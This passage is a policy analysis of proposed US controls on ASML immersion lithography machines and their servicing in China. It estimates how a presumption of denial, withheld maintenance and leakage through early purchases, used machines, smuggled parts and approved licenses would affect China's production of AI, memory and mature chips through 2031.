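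Each machine taken from 28 nm work would reduce China's output of mature wafers by up to 12,500 a month. Moving 32 to 58 fully occupied machines would therefore sacrifice 400,000 to 725,000 mature wafers a month to gain 80,000 advanced ones. No commercial chipmaker would want that trade at ordinary prices, but the government could insist on it. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that in 2024 state-owned enterprises provided most of the Chinese revenue of the five toolmakers it investigated, and that their share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue had more than doubled in two years. The government therefore owns much of the equipment it would want to redirect.

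To move an immersion machine, engineers have to take it apart, reinstall it and recalibrate it, usually with ASML's help. Under the June amendment, a transfer to another buyer in China would also need a license. A fab can avoid all this by leaving the machine where it is and starting to make finer chips there, as Hua Hong has begun to do with SMIC's processes.

There are obstacles to converting a fab, though. A 7 nm line needs better etching, deposition and measuring tools than a 28 nm line, and these have been harder for China to buy. Under the bill, a fab that began making advanced chips would also become a key facility and lose easy access to almost all kinds of American parts. Its owner would have reason to hide the change, however, and officials have been slow to notice such changes before. These obstacles would probably slow the expansion of AI chip production more than any shortage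 of immersion machines would.

If China could still get its machines serviced, a presumption of denial would probably slow production of mature chips first and AI chips last. This is nearly the opposite of what the bill's sponsors want, although slower growth in mature chips would please those who see China's share of that market as a threat.

Losing servicing could hurt advanced production before mature production. CTS's figures give the 1980i a machine-matched overlay of 2.5 nm, which is also the machine's entire overlay budget in a 7 nm process. If worn parts let the overlay error grow to 3 nm, the machine could still print 28 nm chips but would no longer be accurate enough for critical 7 nm layers, at least when a wafer moves between machines. Advanced production would then suffer even if the number of working machines stayed the same.

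SMIC could protect itself for a while by choosing the most accurate machines and taking parts from the others. To make 100,000 wafers a month, it would need to keep perhaps 40 to 72 machines in good condition, including spares. In the severe version of the model, 128 machines would still be working at the end of 2031, but their total running time would equal that of only 64 machines today. That would be barely enough to meet the government's target and would leave almost nothing for memory or mature chips. In the milder versions, AI chips would still be the last to be cut, provided enough machines stay within tolerance.

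### Memory and mature chips

CXMT's DRAM production is more vulnerable than logic production because CXMT processes far more wafers than SMIC's advanced lines do. If each of its 250,000 wafers a month needed 20 immersion exposures (a figure assumed only for scale), CXMT would need about 33 machines before allowing for spares, and 17 more to expand by 50%. Newer generations of DRAM have finer patterns and need more exposures, so CXMT would need additional machines to improve its product even if its output stayed the same.

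SemiAnalysis expected high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow from 2% to only 12% of CXMT's wafers during 2026, and CXMT can get those wafers by making less ordinary memory. A shortage of immersion machines would therefore first reduce production of memory for phones and computers, while HBM production would keep growing as long as CXMT could get the tools to stack and bond it. The shortage would affect YMTC's flash memory even less, because flash gains capacity mainly through more layers.

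Most of the lost growth would be in mature chips, but only some mature chips would be affected. Dry machines, which the June amendment leaves outside the countrywide control, can print the coarser generations, so a Chinese company that makes simple power or control chips might not be affected at all. A company planning a new 28 nm or 40 nm fab would have trouble starting it, because it would need to find a fab owner willing to give up immersion machines.

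Chinese machines could soften this part of the shortage first. Toolmakers plan about 20 immersion machines for 2027. Even at half the speed of ASML's machines, they would equal ten imported ones, slightly more than the eight or so retired each year in the model. Machines not good enough for 7 nm would still help, because using them for 28 nm work would free ASML machines for finer chips. However, large-scale replacement is unlikely within the five years, according to AI Futures Project's forecast.

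### When memory or yield is the tighter limit

An AI processor needs both logic dies and memory, so the scarcer of the two limits how many Huawei can ship. Half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expected in 2026 use HBM. If HBM is the scarcer part, giving SMIC ten more immersion machines or taking ten away would not change how many of these chips Huawei can ship. The presumption of denial would affect that number only once CXMT's memory production had caught up with SMIC's production of logic dies. The bill's limits on bonding equipment would affect it sooner.

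The other half use slower memory, and logic production may well be the limit for them. Even then, SMIC could be short of wafers because it is waiting for etching tools, or for its engineers to get a new line working, rather than because it lacks lithography machines.

A fab can make up for low yield by processing more wafers, but that takes more machine time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, says multipatterning leads to larger dies, lower yields and longer production times. With the yield formula used earlier, a rise in defects from 0.26 to 0.40 per square centimeter would cut the share of working 400 mm² dies from 35% to 20%, so SMIC would need about 1.75 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

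A large fleet is therefore more valuable to a fab with low yields than to one with high yields. But SMIC could expand more cheaply by raising its yields. Going from 20% to 35% would give it 75% more chips without buying, moving or repairing any machines. Rules on new machines would not prevent that. Withholding servicing might, since a machine with worse overlay produces more defects as well as fewer wafers.

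### The American Enterprise Institute's forecast

In *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, April 2026), Fedasiuk and Torres make the most direct case for the presumption of denial. They are nearly certain that the immersion machines already in China can print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei is aiming for in 2026.

Fedasiuk and Torres start with the 90 or so immersion machines that China bought in 2024. Running nonstop, those machines could make 217 million passes a year. They estimate that multipatterning takes one and a half to two times as many immersion machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. They conclude that even with terrible yields, one year's purchases could sustain production of several million 7 nm-class wafers. They don't publish the number of passes per wafer they assumed, but the 30 to 54 used earlier would give 4 million to 7 million wafers a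 year if the machines never stopped, or 3 million to 5.4 million at 75% running time. Their result is therefore reasonable as a ceiling.

Meeting the die forecast would take only a tiny part of that. The earlier estimate for Huawei's Ascend 910C was 14 working dies per wafer. At that rate, 1.6 million dies would take about 114,000 wafers a year, or 9,500 a month. Two to four immersion machines could do the exposures for that many wafers. The 90 machines bought in 2024 could process at least 25 times as many wafers as Huawei's target requires.

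The forecast is therefore very likely right about what the machines can do, and it may be too low on output, since Epoch AI's 1.5 million processors would contain about 3 million dies. But the forecast is weak evidence that refusing more machines would reduce the number of AI chips. If a few machines are enough for Huawei's target and China has more than 340, something other than the number of machines is limiting Huawei. Fedasiuk and Torres name memory and packaging as bottlenecks, though they consider logic the most consequential and the hardest to replicate. They also estimate that, even with these machines, China has only 1% to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry.

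Their argument is stronger over the longer run. China wants far more AI chips than it makes now, and each additional machine lets it expand advanced production without making fewer mature chips. They recommend that Congress order three measures together. The first would control lithography machines by what they can do instead of what the buyer declares. The second, a countrywide presumption of denial, would stop unlisted Chinese companies from buying them legally. The third would have officials work with allies to end servicing of machines in China that can make near-frontier chips. If diplomacy failed, the United States could use its foreign direct product rule as a last resort.

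The first two measures fit together less well than Fedasiuk and Torres suggest. They want capability thresholds based on features such as overlay and aperture, which they say would still allow exports of some immersion machines. But any overlay threshold would reopen the gap that the June amendment closes by dropping the overlay test.

The third measure accounts for most of the effect in the model. Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that without it, China's existing machines could keep running indefinitely and undermine the other restrictions. This measure has also drawn the most serious technical objection.

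### Whether China would learn from maintaining the machines

@lithos_graphein raised that objection in November 2026. Because the author is pseudonymous, readers can't check the claimed experience or know whether the author has a financial interest in ASML's sales, so they can judge the argument only on its merits.

@lithos_graphein compares making ASML abandon its machines in China to leaving 350 stealth bombers there. China would gain most from the operating data, which ASML uses to improve its designs. @lithos_graphein thinks China's own efforts will otherwise keep failing, so Washington can wait while the chips China makes on today's machines become obsolete. A later installment is supposed to set out an alternative that limits advanced production through rules on how fabs operate.

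The claim that the United States benefits as time passes depends on whether many weaker chips can replace a smaller number of better ones. CNAS thinks they can to a considerable extent, because China can build enough power stations to run them. On that view, an old 7 nm line still adds usable computing power every month, even if no one outside China would want its chips.

CNAS also expects the loss of servicing to slow Chinese toolmakers. China has a limited number of first-rate lithography engineers, and if they had to repair ASML's machines, they would have less time to design new ones. This is plausible for the first few years, but repair work also trains engineers, so the shortage might ease over time. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, goes further and argues that continued American and allied servicing speeds up China's development of immersion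 machines. One possible reason is that a fab testing a Chinese machine depends on foreign engineers to keep the rest of the production line running.

There is some evidence that Chinese engineers can manage without ASML. Independent engineers have reportedly fitted better stages and sensors to older machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres mention reports that Chinese engineers built their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's equipment. CNAS states that only ASML can maintain the machines, but these reports make it doubtful that this will remain true. They also weaken @lithos_graphein's warning, because much of the learning would already be happening while ASML is still present.

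*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) examines what China could gain from physical access to an EUV machine or its parts. An engineer can measure a lens in a dismantled machine without learning how Zeiss polished it. The same problem applies to immersion optics, though the older technology should be easier to copy. Operating data could help with calibration and control software, but China would still lack the factories to make the lenses and lasers.

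The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. Over five years, China would almost certainly lose more machine time from withheld servicing than it gained from new machines, since Aishengna is starting from about five machines a year. Over 15 years, the experience might be worth more to China than the lost output. A government that cares most about AI chips made before 2032 should therefore find the case for withholding servicing stronger than one that wants to preserve ASML's lead into the 2040s.

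CTS proposes a narrower measure, restricting spare parts and maintenance only for advanced fabs. This resembles the stricter part of the June amendment. ASML would keep its engineers in most Chinese fabs and its control of the machines there, so China would take over fewer machines. Advanced fabs would probably try to get parts from mature ones. ASML could notice if a customer kept ordering replacements for the same module, but this would help enforce the restriction only if ASML told licensing officials.

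### Leakage

In the model, Chinese fabs retire about eight machines in the first year. If eight a year got in despite the rule, the fleet would stay the same size, so a little leakage would cancel the modest decline from a ban on new machines. If fabs lost servicing and retired 10% of their machines a year, they would need 39 in the first year to replace the losses, and the same leakage would offset much less of the decline.

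| Leakage, with servicing allowed | Machines | Capacity at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 |
| Purchases before the deadline | 37 once | 99 |
| Used or diverted machines | 10 a year | 103 |
| Licenses approved despite the presumption | 33 a year | 131 |

China's most predictable response would be to buy machines early. At the 2024 pace, it could receive 37 machines before the December bill's deadline, enough to offset nearly five years of retirements. In Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir describes a buying spree ahead of earlier controls large enough to show up in national trade statistics. But ASML can't expand production quickly, and it may not have many machines to spare in 2026 because other customers are short of them. The Dutch government could also withhold licenses as soon as the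 bill passed.

Used machines are harder to track because the seller is another chipmaker instead of ASML. Fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere replace old immersion machines, and Chinese buyers already get parts from dismantled ones. The bill covers reexports, so a sale from a third country to China would need a license if American rules reached the machine. This is harder to enforce against a broker than against ASML, but the buyer would still have to reinstall and realign the machine without the manufacturer's help.

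Immersion machines would be harder to divert through third countries than AI chips, for which such diversion is common. Suri describes smugglers using a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels from Nvidia servers so they could reattach the labels elsewhere. ASML ships only about 130 immersion machines a year, usually helps to install them, and would expect to service each one where it was sold. A front company in another country would need a believable fab to put the machine in.

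Smuggling components is more realistic than smuggling whole machines. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that China could buy restricted components separately and assemble them at home, but they point out that this is much harder and slower than buying a complete machine. They would control whole machines first and vital components later. For machines already in China, component controls should arguably come first. A smuggled laser or lens element that returns a broken 1980i to service is worth nearly as much to a fab as a new machine, and is small enough to ship in a crate. If governments withheld servicing, trade in spare parts would probably become the largest gap in the controls.

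Licenses granted despite the presumption could let in more machines than smuggling would. BIS approved 67% of applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List from 2018 to 2023. If licensing officials approved the same share of the 50 machines that China would otherwise import each year, 33 would still arrive annually and capacity would grow by 31% in five years. That estimate is probably too high, because sellers would file fewer applications and lithography machines are more sensitive than many of the items in those applications. But even if officials approved only one machine in five, the fleet would grow slightly. The presumption would reduce China's capacity only if officials refused nearly every application, year after year, or if they also restricted servicing.
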